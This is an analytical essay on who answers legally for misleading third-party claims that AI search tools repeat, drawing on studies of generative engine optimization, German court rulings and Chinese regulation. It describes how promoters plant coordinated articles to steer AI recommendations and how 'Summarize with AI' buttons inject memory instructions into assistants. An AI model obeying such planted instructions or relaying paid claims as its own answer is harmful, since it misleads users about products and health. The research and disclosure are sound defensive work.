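# Responsibility of AI intermediaries for misleading third-party claims they pass on

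## What happens when an AI tool repeats someone else's claim

AI search tools answer questions by reading web pages and restating what they find. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results, work this way, as do chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini when they search the web. The operator of such a tool is an AI intermediary because it stands between the people who wrote the pages and the person who reads the answer. Many of those writers are promoters, meaning that they gain when people believe a claim or are paid by someone who gains. The tool may restate a promoter's claim as its answer. Courts and regulators have only begun to settle how much checking the AI intermediary owes the reader before that happens.

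Google reports that AI Overviews reach more than 2 billion users. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) point out that many of these users may not realize a machine wrote the text. How often an overview appears depends on the search. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) found overviews for 51.5% of a sample of real users' queries in December 2025. Xu and colleagues found them for only 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, but for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions.

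### From question to answer

The system usually begins by turning one question into several searches. In an example from Google's guide for website owners, someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model generates further searches such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the tool rewrites the question as one or more targeted searches, reviews the first results, and may then run narrower searches.

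Each search uses an index, a catalogue of pages that a search engine has already collected. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, describe two passes. A fast first pass gathers candidate pages by signals such as shared keywords. A finer second pass scores how closely each candidate matches the question in meaning, and only the k highest-scoring pages go to the language model. A small change in score near the cutoff can therefore add a source to the answer or remove it. When Wen and colleagues reworded 30 questions and put both versions to seven OpenAI and Gemini models, every rewording changed the set of websites that the Gemini models cited.

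These relevance scores do not measure truth. Google adds that its ranking favors high-quality content and that other systems block spam, which should keep out a lot of poor material. But these checks apply to pages rather than individual claims, so a page that passes them can still contain a false claim.

The language model then uses the selected passages to write an answer to the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. The tool shows the user a few paragraphs, with links beside or beneath them to pages that should support the answer.

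*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) contrasts the ranked list of independent pages that a traditional search engine returns with the single coherent response that newer tools write. In the list, a hospital's page and a shop's page appear under their own names and titles, and the reader decides which to open, whereas the response combines what both pages say into one text.

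A reader also cannot treat the ordinary search results below an AI Overview as the evidence for it. Grossman and colleagues found that, of the pages that appeared in either the Overview or the ordinary results, an average of 18% appeared in both. For keyword searches taken from Amazon shoppers, the figure was 8%. In a randomized field experiment cited by Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified Misguidance* that users rarely check the pages linked inside the answer either.

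### Three ways an answer can mislead

Sometimes the model fabricates a claim that isn't in any of its sources. Xu and colleagues found a claim in an AI Overview that tickets for the 2026 Coachella music festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS.

Distortion is different because the source addresses the point but the answer gets it wrong. Another overview in the same study described Artemis II, a crewed space mission, as orbiting the Moon, although a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

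A faithful relay, meaning an answer that reports its source correctly, also misleads when the source is wrong. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Germain describes a deliberately silly example in which both companies' tools told anyone who asked that Germain could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist on Earth. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) records that the evidence was a blog post Germain had made up.

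In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT soon treated it as real, in some cases when users had asked only about discolored eyelids. The preprints included thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one included a statement that the whole paper was made up. The chatbots may have absorbed the claim from their training data rather than found it through live search. Some scientists also cited the fake preprints, which will matter to anyone who wants to hold an AI intermediary to the standard of a careful human reader, because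 people made the same mistake.

Xu and colleagues split the overviews they collected into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. About 89% of all claims, and about 95% of health claims, matched the cited pages. Those pages contained no support for 7.0% of all claims, directly contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. The 7.0% is probably too high, because the researchers did not read the social media and video pages that some overviews cited. The study did not check whether the cited pages were accurate, so it does not measure how often overviews faithfully repeat false sources.

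### Source matching and truth checking

Source matching checks whether the page cited for each statement in an answer supports it. Truth checking tests the source's own claim against independent evidence. Source matching catches fabrication and distortion, but it cannot catch a false claim that the AI tool repeats accurately. Accurate repetition of false claims is therefore the hardest of the three problems to deal with, and the main subject here.

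In *DREAM*, a system for grading research reports written by AI agents, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "Citation-Alignment Fallacy" for confusing whether a claim matches its citation with whether it is true. They ran a small experiment with 15 pairs of claims, each containing a true claim and a plausible false one that were equally well supported by their citations. They replaced a growing share of the true claims with false ones and scored the results with two graders. The first, from an existing benchmark called DeepResearch Bench, compared claims with their cited pages, and its score stayed the same however many claims were false. The second ignored the citations and searched for outside evidence, and its score fell steadily and closely tracked the true error rate.

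The flat score was nearly guaranteed because every false claim came with a matching citation, so this result is more a demonstration than a discovery. The outside check could have failed but didn't, though it was tested on only 15 pairs and nobody had planted articles online to deceive it.

Suppose that a share q of the claims a tool takes from its sources is false, and that the tool copies every claim accurately. Its source-matching score is then 100%, but a share q of what it states is false, and better copying cannot reduce that share. An AI Overview can therefore be wrong even when it fully meets Google's description of the feature, quoted by Xu and colleagues, as "built to surface information that is backed up by top web results".

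Choosing better sources would lower q, but a tool that reports its sources accurately does not necessarily choose good ones. Seo and colleagues examined 761,495 citations from ten AI models. The answer misreported its source in 30.6% of them, and the type of source was unsuitable for the subject in 27.1%, such as a personal blog for a medical question. In 5.1%, the page's purpose did not fit the user's need. If these three failures were independent, all three would occur together in 0.051 × 0.306 × 0.271, or about 0.42%, of citations, which matches the observed rate. Claude Haiku, the model that reported its sources most accurately, still drew 30.1% of its citations from unsuitable sources.

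Readers are unlikely to notice that an AI tool's claim comes from a marketing source unless they open the links. When asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs.

### An invented case: the lung pill

In a hypothetical case, a supplement maker hires a marketing agency, which publishes forty "top ten" articles about lung supplements on platforms where anyone can post. Every article ranks the maker's pill first and cites a nonexistent clinical trial in its favor. When a user asks an AI tool which supplement helps the lungs, the tool names the pill as its own answer and links to three of the forty articles.

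The maker and the trial are fictitious, but the trade is real and is called generative engine optimization (GEO). It means writing and placing web content so that AI answers will mention or favor a client. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found vendors in China openly offering it for dietary supplements.

This answer passes source matching, because the pill does rank first in all three articles and all three cite a trial. OpenAI advises people to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer, but that is source matching by hand, and here it would only make the user more confident. The company also recommends using an authoritative source when accuracy matters. That is better advice, but someone who already knew where to find reliable information on lung supplements might not have asked the tool.

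Someone checking the claim could start by searching for the trial in a public register of clinical trials or a database of medical papers, and would find nothing. Real trials sometimes go unregistered or unpublished, so an empty search is weaker evidence than a contradiction, but it is a strong reason not to recommend the pill based on that trial. Another general web search would be a poor substitute because it might well return some of the other thirty-seven articles, and a system that counted them as confirmation would give the claim a higher confidence rating for each copy the maker had bought.

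A traditional list of links would also have shown the user these articles, but as a series of similar titles from unfamiliar sites, perhaps with a hospital's page among them. Some users would have doubted the articles as a result.

### Who might answer for the harm

The harm may be only the price of a bottle, or it may be a delayed visit to a doctor. Five parties contributed to it. Wen and colleagues describe four of them in a similar story about an office chair: a user who wants neutral advice, an AI platform that wants to give a helpful answer, a retailer that wants sales, and an optimization firm that works to get the retailer into the answer. The fifth is the platform that hosts the articles.

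The maker has the weakest defense, since it paid for the claim and was in a position to know that no trial had taken place. The agency's responsibility depends on what it knew. Wen and colleagues distinguish honest firms, which use optimization to make facts clearer and add legitimate citations, from malicious ones, which use it to fabricate statistics and endorsements. An agency that made up the trial is plainly malicious by this standard, but one that took the maker's word for it is harder to classify. The hosting platform stored the articles and may never have looked at them. The user relied on the answer without checking it, although the obvious check would have confirmed it.

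The AI intermediary invented nothing, but it chose three pages, removed the context in which a reader might have recognized them as advertising, and put their conclusion in its own words. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that this kind of rewriting makes a company more like a newspaper than a telephone line, and they welcome a German ruling that held Google liable for its summaries. They compare such a company to one that hires human writers and is responsible for inaccuracies in what they write. The comparison works well when the AI fabricates or distorts a claim. But the lung-pill answer accurately summarizes inaccurate pages, and showing that the summarizer should be liable for that requires a further argument.

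The AI intermediary's responsibility depends largely on the kind of liability. Under negligence, it would owe compensation if it had failed to take the care a reasonable operator would take and that failure had caused the harm. Under strict liability, it would owe compensation however careful it had been. Under a notice-based duty, it would have to act only after someone reported the claim about the pill as false or unlawful.

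The three rules would lead to very different results for the lung pill. In a negligence case, the parties would dispute what reasonable care includes. If matching the source is enough, the AI intermediary wins. If reasonable care also requires looking up a trial before citing it as a reason to recommend a pill, the intermediary probably loses. Strict liability removes that question, and the operator must decide whether checking claims costs less than paying damages. A notice-based duty is the cheapest of the three to comply with, but it doesn't protect people who ask before the first complaint arrives, and buyers who believe the answer have no reason to complain.

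## How promoters get their claims into AI answers

In the lung-pill case, the supplement maker paid a marketing agency and paid the AI intermediary nothing. GEO firms sell the same arrangement to real clients. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed AI companies' public documentation as of May 2026. They found that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were selling labeled ads, visually distinct from the answer, and that none of them documented an auction for a place in the answer's own text. Qiu and Mei treat outsiders who steer answers through the pages a tool retrieves as a separate problem, one of platform security rather than disclosure, and GEO of the lung-pill kind falls into that category. The AI intermediary cannot label such a claim as advertising unless it first works out that somebody paid for it.

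Wen and colleagues pieced together what GEO firms do from the firms' own websites and blogs. The firms use language models to predict the many ways a customer might word a question, and write material to suit each. They post it on the client's site and on outside platforms that AI tools often cite, such as Reddit, then query the live tools repeatedly to see whether the client appears. Most academic experiments start with promotional text that has already reached the model, so they reveal little about how often it gets that far on the open web.

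Vendors promise clients prominent placement in AI answers. In Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*, an account of a Chinese television investigation, a vendor surnamed Wang claims to have had more than 200 clients in a year and to be able to get a client into the top three on any AI platform. Wang says that new articles are needed continually because the tools change weekly. Another vendor, Zhang, describes building up a chain of evidence until the AI, having compared many sources, puts the client first. Zhang evidently expects AI tools to cross-check sources, and so supplies sources that agree. According to the China Media Project (2026), a three-month subscription costs between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (roughly $520 to $4,765).

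### A network traced from two paid articles

To find out who publishes such material, Tang and colleagues invented a company and ordered two articles about it from a commercial GEO vendor. The articles appeared on Bilibili, a Chinese video site that also hosts text, and on 360kuai, an article platform that belongs to a search company. This showed that the two accounts behind them carried paid articles. The researchers then picked out other clients' names from the accounts' past articles, searched the platforms for those names and examined every account that turned up. They later added Baijiahao, the self-publishing platform of the search company Baidu.

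An account counted as part of the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one sign of coordination. It might promote several clients, share a title with another account promoting the same client, or post about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. The search found 3,755 accounts. The researchers collected articles from about half of them and excluded genuine news outlets, which left 1,985 accounts and 466,357 placements, their term for articles they infer to be paid promotion.

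Both totals are rough. Only 11% of the placements have an identified client's name in the title, and software classified the rest from the wording of titles or the account's history. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles. The researchers tested their rule for accounts on a sample of 72, and 60 of the 65 accounts it accepted belonged to the network. But 65 of the 72 belonged to the network, so a rule that accepted every account would have done nearly as well, and the researchers' rule wrongly accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts. The network may also be more than one business, since a client who hired two agencies would link the accounts of both. The totals may also be too low, because the researchers estimate that they found only about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts their method could have reached.

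Earlier studies of Chinese search spam found mostly gambling, counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies, but this network promotes ordinary goods and services. Among its placements for lesser-known brands, 36% are for consumer goods, 17% for health products and 14% for financial services. Tang and colleagues caution that a brand may have bought distribution without knowing how its agency carries it out, which matters in judging how much the brand is to blame.

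Hardly anyone reads the accounts directly. The median network account on Bilibili has nine followers, so the articles depend on search engines and AI tools to reach readers. Many accounts use names that suggest a news outlet or an expert, and they repost real news between placements. The writing has also changed to suit search engines and AI tools. On the network's main Bilibili accounts, the share of placements with a product ranking or a question about which brand to choose rose from 16% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese AI assistants were adding web search. New accounts drove most of the increase, and accounts active in both years barely changed. One title pattern, a question about which liver-support tablets are best and safest, appears 448 times across 176 accounts.

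The timing of their posts indicates that the accounts are not as independent as they look. Of the Bilibili titles that reappeared on Baijiahao, 49% did so within an hour. Tang and colleagues therefore want AI providers to treat such a cluster of accounts as one source.

### What nine assistants cited

In October 2026 the researchers asked nine AI assistants for recommendations in product categories that the network targets. They could retrieve 1,580 of the distinct pages the assistants cited, and they measured the network's share of these in three ways. The strict count, 4.5%, includes only pages by a network account. The extended count, 7.2%, adds pages whose title or byline matches the network's, which catches copies on other sites. The broad count, 20%, adds every page that names the client, including honest reviews.

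In a separate round they chose 14 clients with sustained campaigns, asked one category question for each, and recorded how often the answer named the client and how often it named the category's leading brand. Tang and colleagues report these results:

| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad | Client named | Leader named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
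| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | n/a | n/a |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |
| All | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% | 52% | 68% |

ChatGPT cited no page that the researchers could trace to the network's accounts or to copies of their articles. Its 16% consists entirely of pages that mention a client, some of which may be genuine coverage. Wenxin is at the other extreme, largely because 27% of its citations in this round went to Baijiahao. Baidu runs both Wenxin and Baijiahao, so one company is both the AI intermediary and the hosting platform, which were separate parties in the lung-pill case.

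The percentages do not describe AI answers in general. The researchers modeled their questions on the titles of the network's own articles, which probably raised the network's share. They also reached ChatGPT and Gemini through programming interfaces and used older models (2024 versions of GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Flash), so someone using either chatbot in late 2026 might see different results.

### Named, but because of the promotion?

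The assistants named obscure brands in 52% of answers and market leaders in 68%, but with only 14 questions, the gap is not statistically significant. The rate for obscure brands also varied widely by category. In five categories, including exam preparation and home storage devices, the assistants named the vendor's client in at least 79% of answers. In four others, including cat food and air conditioners, they did so in 17% or fewer.

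The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these brands anyway. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the recommendation of a particular product, u is the user's preferences, and c is the context, such as the question. do(π) means that someone carries out the promotion π, and do(∅) means that no one does. Tang and colleagues measured something close to the first probability, which averaged 0.52. They could not measure the second because the articles were already online. If the second were 0.50, the campaigns would have achieved almost nothing, and if it were 0.10, they would account for most of the clients' visibility. Some clients do have independent coverage. Answers named the client in 59% of cases when a cited page named it and in 15% otherwise,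 but we would expect such a gap whether the page was planted or honest.

The number of placements the 14 clients had in the previous year was not significantly related to how often the assistants named them, and a separate test of 40 other clients found the same. These results weaken the claim by some vendors that clients need to publish constantly. They do not show that placements are useless, because every client in both tests had some, and one article that the assistant retrieves may have as much effect as a hundred.

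### One king and four queens

Promotional claims about a road-bike brand that Tang and colleagues call Client 2 appeared in AI answers. Between June 2024 and September 2026, a network of 188 accounts published 1,185 placements naming the brand. Many described a supposedly traditional hierarchy of bicycle makers, "one king and four queens", with Client 2 as king. When the researchers asked for a ranking of road-bike brands, Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of its three answers, and Gemini repeated it from one of the network's Bilibili articles. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed Client 2's title to commercial promotion.

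Wenxin's answer would easily pass source matching, since 51 of the 98 references behind its answers had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. Truth checking is harder here than for the lung pill because no register records which bicycle is king. A checker could at least check whether anyone used the phrase before the campaign began. The AI Overviews result suggests that a search tool can reach a more skeptical answer, but one case doesn't show how often it would. The researchers also can't say exactly where Wenxin got the claim. It cited a page on the car website PCauto that shares a 2,630-character passage with one of the network's articles, and either could have copied the other.

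The same data include a case similar to the lung pill, in which the assistants cited a ranking of brands of quercetin, a plant compound sold as a supplement, on the website Sina Finance. The ranking put the promoted brand first and credited it with a "lung-clearing effect" 87% ahead.

Assistants did better when a public record against the client was online. When asked whether a stock-advisory client was reliable, they mentioned its regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers, although a fifth of the answers also cited a network article defending the firm. This is reassuring only for that firm and for questions where the user already has a name to ask about. When asked which GEO vendors were good, the assistants named a vendor that the network promotes in 21 of 25 answers.

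### Tests with invented products

An invented product provides the baseline that the network study lacks. No AI tool would recommend the product unless somebody had planted information about it, so the second probability in Qiu and Mei's formula is practically zero.

China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, ran such a test for its annual consumer-rights program on March 15, 2026. At its request, an industry insider invented a fitness wristband, the Apollo-9, with absurd features such as "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that the insider used GEO software to produce more than ten fake articles, and that two AI models ranked the wristband highly within days. According to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026),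 a chatbot suggested the Apollo-9 to people who just asked for smart wristbands to buy. The demonstration proves that the method can work, but a single televised success doesn't show how often it does.

Germain's hot-dog test required even less. Germain recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* following up a tip that companies were influencing AI tools just by publishing articles on their own websites. Germain's article, on a personal site with little traffic, cited an imaginary contest in South Dakota. But Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that the subject was easy to dominate because almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating technology journalists.

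### Whether weak sources only fill a gap

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) support a more general form of that objection in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They studied chatbots that refer to Kremlin disinformation and attributed the references to information gaps, not manipulation. A data void is a subject with so little reliable material that a search returns whatever exists. If voids explain most bad answers, publishing better material may do more good than looking for planted articles, and an AI intermediary that used a poor source can say that it had no better one.

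The hot-dog test fits this explanation, and so does the case of the stock-advisory firm, since the assistants reported the penalty once there was something to report. The Apollo-9 wristband fits less well. Nobody else had written about this fake product, but many people have written about wristbands in general, and the chatbot still recommended it.

Tang and colleagues also have a little evidence from ordinary products. If assistants name obscure clients because coverage is thin, one might expect them to do so less often in categories with a dominant brand. Assistants named clients in 54% of answers in categories where the leading brand appeared at least half the time, and in 47% in other categories, a difference that could easily be chance. The test is crude because a category with a famous brand may still lack good independent reviews.

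The comparison by Grossman and colleagues is stronger evidence against the gap explanation, at least for Google. For the same queries, ordinary Google results were significantly more likely than AI Overviews to include popular websites and those of governments and educational institutions. Such sites can be wrong, but Google's own search engine had found them. AI Overviews were also less likely to cite sites that block Google's AI crawler, even though the tool could still use their content. The apparent shortage of good sources may therefore come partly from how the tool selects them.

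Promoters can also exploit gaps in independent coverage. They do best with questions that no independent writer has answered, and which brand of liver-support tablet is safest may well be such a question. The AI intermediary then has nothing better to cite. That excuses the lack of a good source, but the intermediary could still tell the user that it found no independent evidence, instead of naming a brand.

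### Instructions hidden behind a button

Microsoft (2026) describes a method that bypasses the competition for a place in search results. Some companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking one opens the user's own AI assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, which also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Assistants with a memory feature keep saved facts across conversations, so the instruction could affect a recommendation weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

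Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The prompts were attempts, and how well they worked varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behavior previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft recommends its own security software for finding these links, so it has some commercial interest in the threat.

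Press coverage tends to conflate this technique with GEO. For example, the China Media Project attributes "AI poisoning" to hidden instructions, although the Apollo-9 demonstration relied on published articles. The difference matters for responsibility because somebody would have to check whether the claim in a planted article is true, whereas an AI intermediary can block a hidden instruction without knowing whether the company's products are any good. Hidden instructions also abuse features that the intermediary designed, namely the memory and the ready-filled link. Microsoft says its protections include separating users' instructions from outside content.

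### China's response

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a four-month campaign against AI abuses at the end of April 2026. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) lists data poisoning among the new targets. The regulator's notice, available in English as GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, classifies malicious GEO marketing as data poisoning, along with forging authoritative data and tampering with training data. The notice also covers people who sell poisoning tools or tutorials online.

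By July, the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). These totals also cover unregistered models, missing AI labels and other offenses, with no separate figure for GEO.

Tang and colleagues found that the number of the network's main Bilibili accounts publishing placements each month did not fall after the March broadcast, which had used ranked lists as its example. Titles with rankings dropped from 50% of placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles built around a buyer's question became more common. Client 2 kept its rankings through August, then abandoned most of them within days. Many of the new articles warned that rankings or AI answers were misleading before giving the brand's "real" position.

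Tang and colleagues claim only that this switch coincided with a September bulletin from the regulator, which they describe as naming GEO marketing. The bulletin, Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), mentions neither GEO nor data poisoning. The April notice mentions both, but it came four months before the switch. The timing is therefore weaker evidence of a reaction to the regulator than it first seems.

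The April notice also places some of the fault with AI services. Under data poisoning, it lists models that answer without cross-checking the sources they cite, warning of risks or marking reference links. GMT8 Press's text does not specify how much cross-checking is enough, but the requirement goes further than source matching. The lung-pill answer would fail it unless the tool had looked beyond the maker's own articles. In July, the regulator praised steps of a different kind. Xinhua mentions, for instance, that DeepSeek had added software to detect anomalies while collecting and preparing data, which does not amount to checking a claim before repeating it.

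The China Media Project accepts that consumers face real harm but distrusts the campaign against "AI poisoning". It argues that official warnings group commercial manipulation with ideological threats, and that the state builds its own political bias into Chinese models. A regulator that requires cross-checking must decide which sources are reliable, and in China the Communist Party claims that authority.

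## Whose statement the answer is in law

A court has to decide who made a claim before it can ask how carefully an AI intermediary should have checked it. The law is generally stricter with those who make a statement than with those who pass on someone else's. The operator is in much the same position as a newspaper if the answer is its own statement, but looks more like a web host or an ordinary search engine if the answer is third-party content. In Europe, hosts and search engines usually have no duty to act until they learn of a problem.

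Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, covers hosts, which store information at a user's request. A host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it removes or blocks the content promptly once it does know. This exemption does not stop courts from ordering a host to end a violation. The platform that stored the forty lung-pill articles could probably rely on the exemption. The AI intermediary has a weaker claim to it, since no user uploaded the answer.

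### A publisher described as a scam

Munich Regional Court I, a first-instance court, dealt with the question at length in May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). The claimants were a publishing house with 12 imprints and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. In January someone had searched Google for the name of the group's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices such as subscription traps. It also linked the publishers to companies they had no connection to. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

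The publishers complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they then used. A similar overview appeared on February 10, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious business. The court nevertheless issued a preliminary injunction against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

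German law distinguishes between a direct "disturber", whose own conduct causes the harm, and an indirect one, who contributes to harm someone else causes. An injunction against either requires no fault. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated search engines as indirect disturbers. It reasoned that a general duty to check the web would threaten their existence, so a search engine has to act only after specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. Google asked for the same treatment, which depended on whether a reasonable average user would think Google had adopted the content as its own.

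LG München I decided that the overview was Google's own statement, partly because of how it was written. The overview did more than list links with short previews. It affirmed the user's suspicion, set out the features of the supposed scam and advised the user what to do, in its own words and in an order that none of the linked pages followed. The court also reasoned that Google had introduced the AI and that only Google could influence its algorithms.

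"Above all", the court continued, the overview made statements that appeared in none of the search results. No linked page connected the publishers with the other companies or accused them of frequently changing names. Nearly every AI answer, including the one about the lung pill, has its own wording and structure, which was the court's first reason, but only some answers contain claims that no source makes. Because the court relied on both reasons and introduced the second with "above all", it is hard to tell whether the first would have been enough.

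The judges also saw a gap in the protection of victims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, someone facing a damaging but not obviously unlawful statement might have nobody to sue, because the websites never made the statement and Google could leave it online. This is a good argument about fabricated statements, but it doesn't extend to claims the AI relays accurately, because the website did make those and the victim can take action against whoever runs it, at least if that person can be found.

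Google argued at the hearing that users can open the links and know that they should not trust AI blindly. According to LG München I, a speaker normally remains liable for a statement even if readers could disprove it through further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. Google's overview made sense on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that a summary would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

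The 2018 ruling had protected search engines because nobody can use the web without them. The Munich judges did not think AI Overviews were essential in this way, since ordinary results already make the web searchable. Google claimed that liability would make AI in search impossible but offered no evidence. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression little weight, because an algorithm generated the text and it did not express anyone's convictions.

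### What the Munich court expected Google to check

The court considered it feasible for Google to check the overview, if necessary by automated means, "at least" by comparing it with the pages it was based on. Google could do this comparison, known as source matching, without contacting the people who wrote those pages. "At least" leaves room for a more demanding check, but the judges did not describe any other method. Google had not even compared the texts after the publishers complained.

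The court left open when the duty to check begins, allowing that it might begin only after somebody reports that a statement may be unlawful. The publishers had done so by email and through the form, so the court didn't need to decide this. It did refuse to limit the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this refusal may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement it is. That seems plausible, since an operator could no longer dismiss a complaint merely because the violation wasn't obvious.

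However, comparing the texts would not have been a complete defense. The court cited the possibility of such a check to explain why liability was reasonable. It did not say that an operator who made the check would escape an injunction, and its treatment of customer reviews suggests that the operator could still face one.

Google submitted reviews and forum posts in which customers complained about the publishers, and argued that the overview had a basis in them. Some of the disputed statements might have come from these pages, including the claims that the publishers ignored written inquiries and demanded money from people who had already paid. LG München I classified these as factual claims that damage a reputation, so whoever makes them has to show that they are true. Reviews by unknown users were not enough, especially since review portals don't verify what people post. Google also failed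 to show that it or its AI had checked the claims in any way. It could not say that it was only passing on the reviewers' views, because it had used them to compose statements that did not appear in those words in any review.

This passage covers more than fabrication. If the reviews had made exactly the same accusations, the overview would have passed source matching, but Google would apparently still have lost unless it could show that the reviewers were right. I would not put too much weight on the passage, because the court never found that the reviews supported those statements, and it found that they did not support the one about subscription traps.

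The rule on burden of proof also exists to protect reputations, and an answer praising a lung pill damages nobody's. But the judges' view of anonymous reviews would apply equally to forty anonymous "top ten" articles.

### Perfume twins in Berlin

Four days later, Berlin Regional Court II reached a different result and refused an injunction (LG Berlin II, 2026). The claimant, which belonged to a perfume and cosmetics group, wanted to stop Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode from naming its brands alongside "scent twins", which are cheaper imitations. When a user asked for twins of a particular perfume, the tools listed sellers and linked to their sites.

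The main claim was under EU trade mark law, which applies only to someone who "uses" a brand name. Use requires active conduct and control, and the name must form part of the company's own commercial communication. LG Berlin II held that Google only created the technical conditions for other people's content to appear. The court reasoned that a reasonably attentive user would recognize the AI text as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to write content of its own. Google therefore did not need to distance itself from the text, in the court's view, even if the AI did not expressly refer to its sources.

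The claim under unfair competition law failed because a perfume seller and a search engine are not competitors. Google received no payment for the links in the AI overviews, and the claimant had not shown that the overviews favored Google's advertisers. Ads for imitations sometimes appeared above an overview, but the court treated them as separate from it.

The facts suggest that the two rulings can be reconciled if the operator is responsible for what its tool makes up and the source is responsible for what the tool passes on. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, notes that the Berlin texts largely stayed within what the ordinary results below them showed. The Munich overview went beyond what its results showed.

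Another explanation is that the legal claims were different. The Berlin claimant had to show trade mark use, whereas the Munich publishers needed to show only that the AI answer was Google's own statement. An answer could be Google's own statement without counting as trade mark use, just as a newspaper that mentions a perfume brand in an article is making its own statement but isn't advertising perfume.

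Neither explanation removes the conflict in the reasoning, because both courts asked whether Google had adopted the content as its own. LG München I thought that users see a self-contained answer from Google, while LG Berlin II thought they see a summary of other people's pages. The courts also disagreed about Google's control. The Munich judges stressed that only Google could influence the algorithms, but the Berlin judges found that Google had no decisive influence on the content and none on the choice of sources.

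That last finding is hard to accept as a general description of AI search. Google designs the system that selects the pages, and Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and ordinary Google results often draw on different pages for the same query. The Berlin court may have meant only that Google did not favor particular businesses, which it discussed next. The claimant had offered no evidence of such favoritism.

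Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach. It argues that holding operators responsible for every generated answer could lead them to suppress too much, and that the Berlin ruling fits better with the established European distinction between content providers and intermediaries. This concern is reasonable for answers that follow their sources but weaker for fabrications, because LG Berlin II assumed that answers depend solely on what third parties have published, which cannot be true of a claim that no source makes.

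Both outcomes are consistent with a distinction between fabricating a claim and faithfully relaying one, although neither court drew it. The Berlin court's reasoning does not easily extend to fabrication, but the Munich court's first reason, about wording and structure, also applies to faithful relay. The courts therefore disagree about faithfully relayed claims, such as the answer recommending the lung pill. The Berlin court also left open what happens after a complaint, because the claimant expressly declined to argue that Google had wrongly failed to act once it knew of other people's violations.

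### Other German rulings

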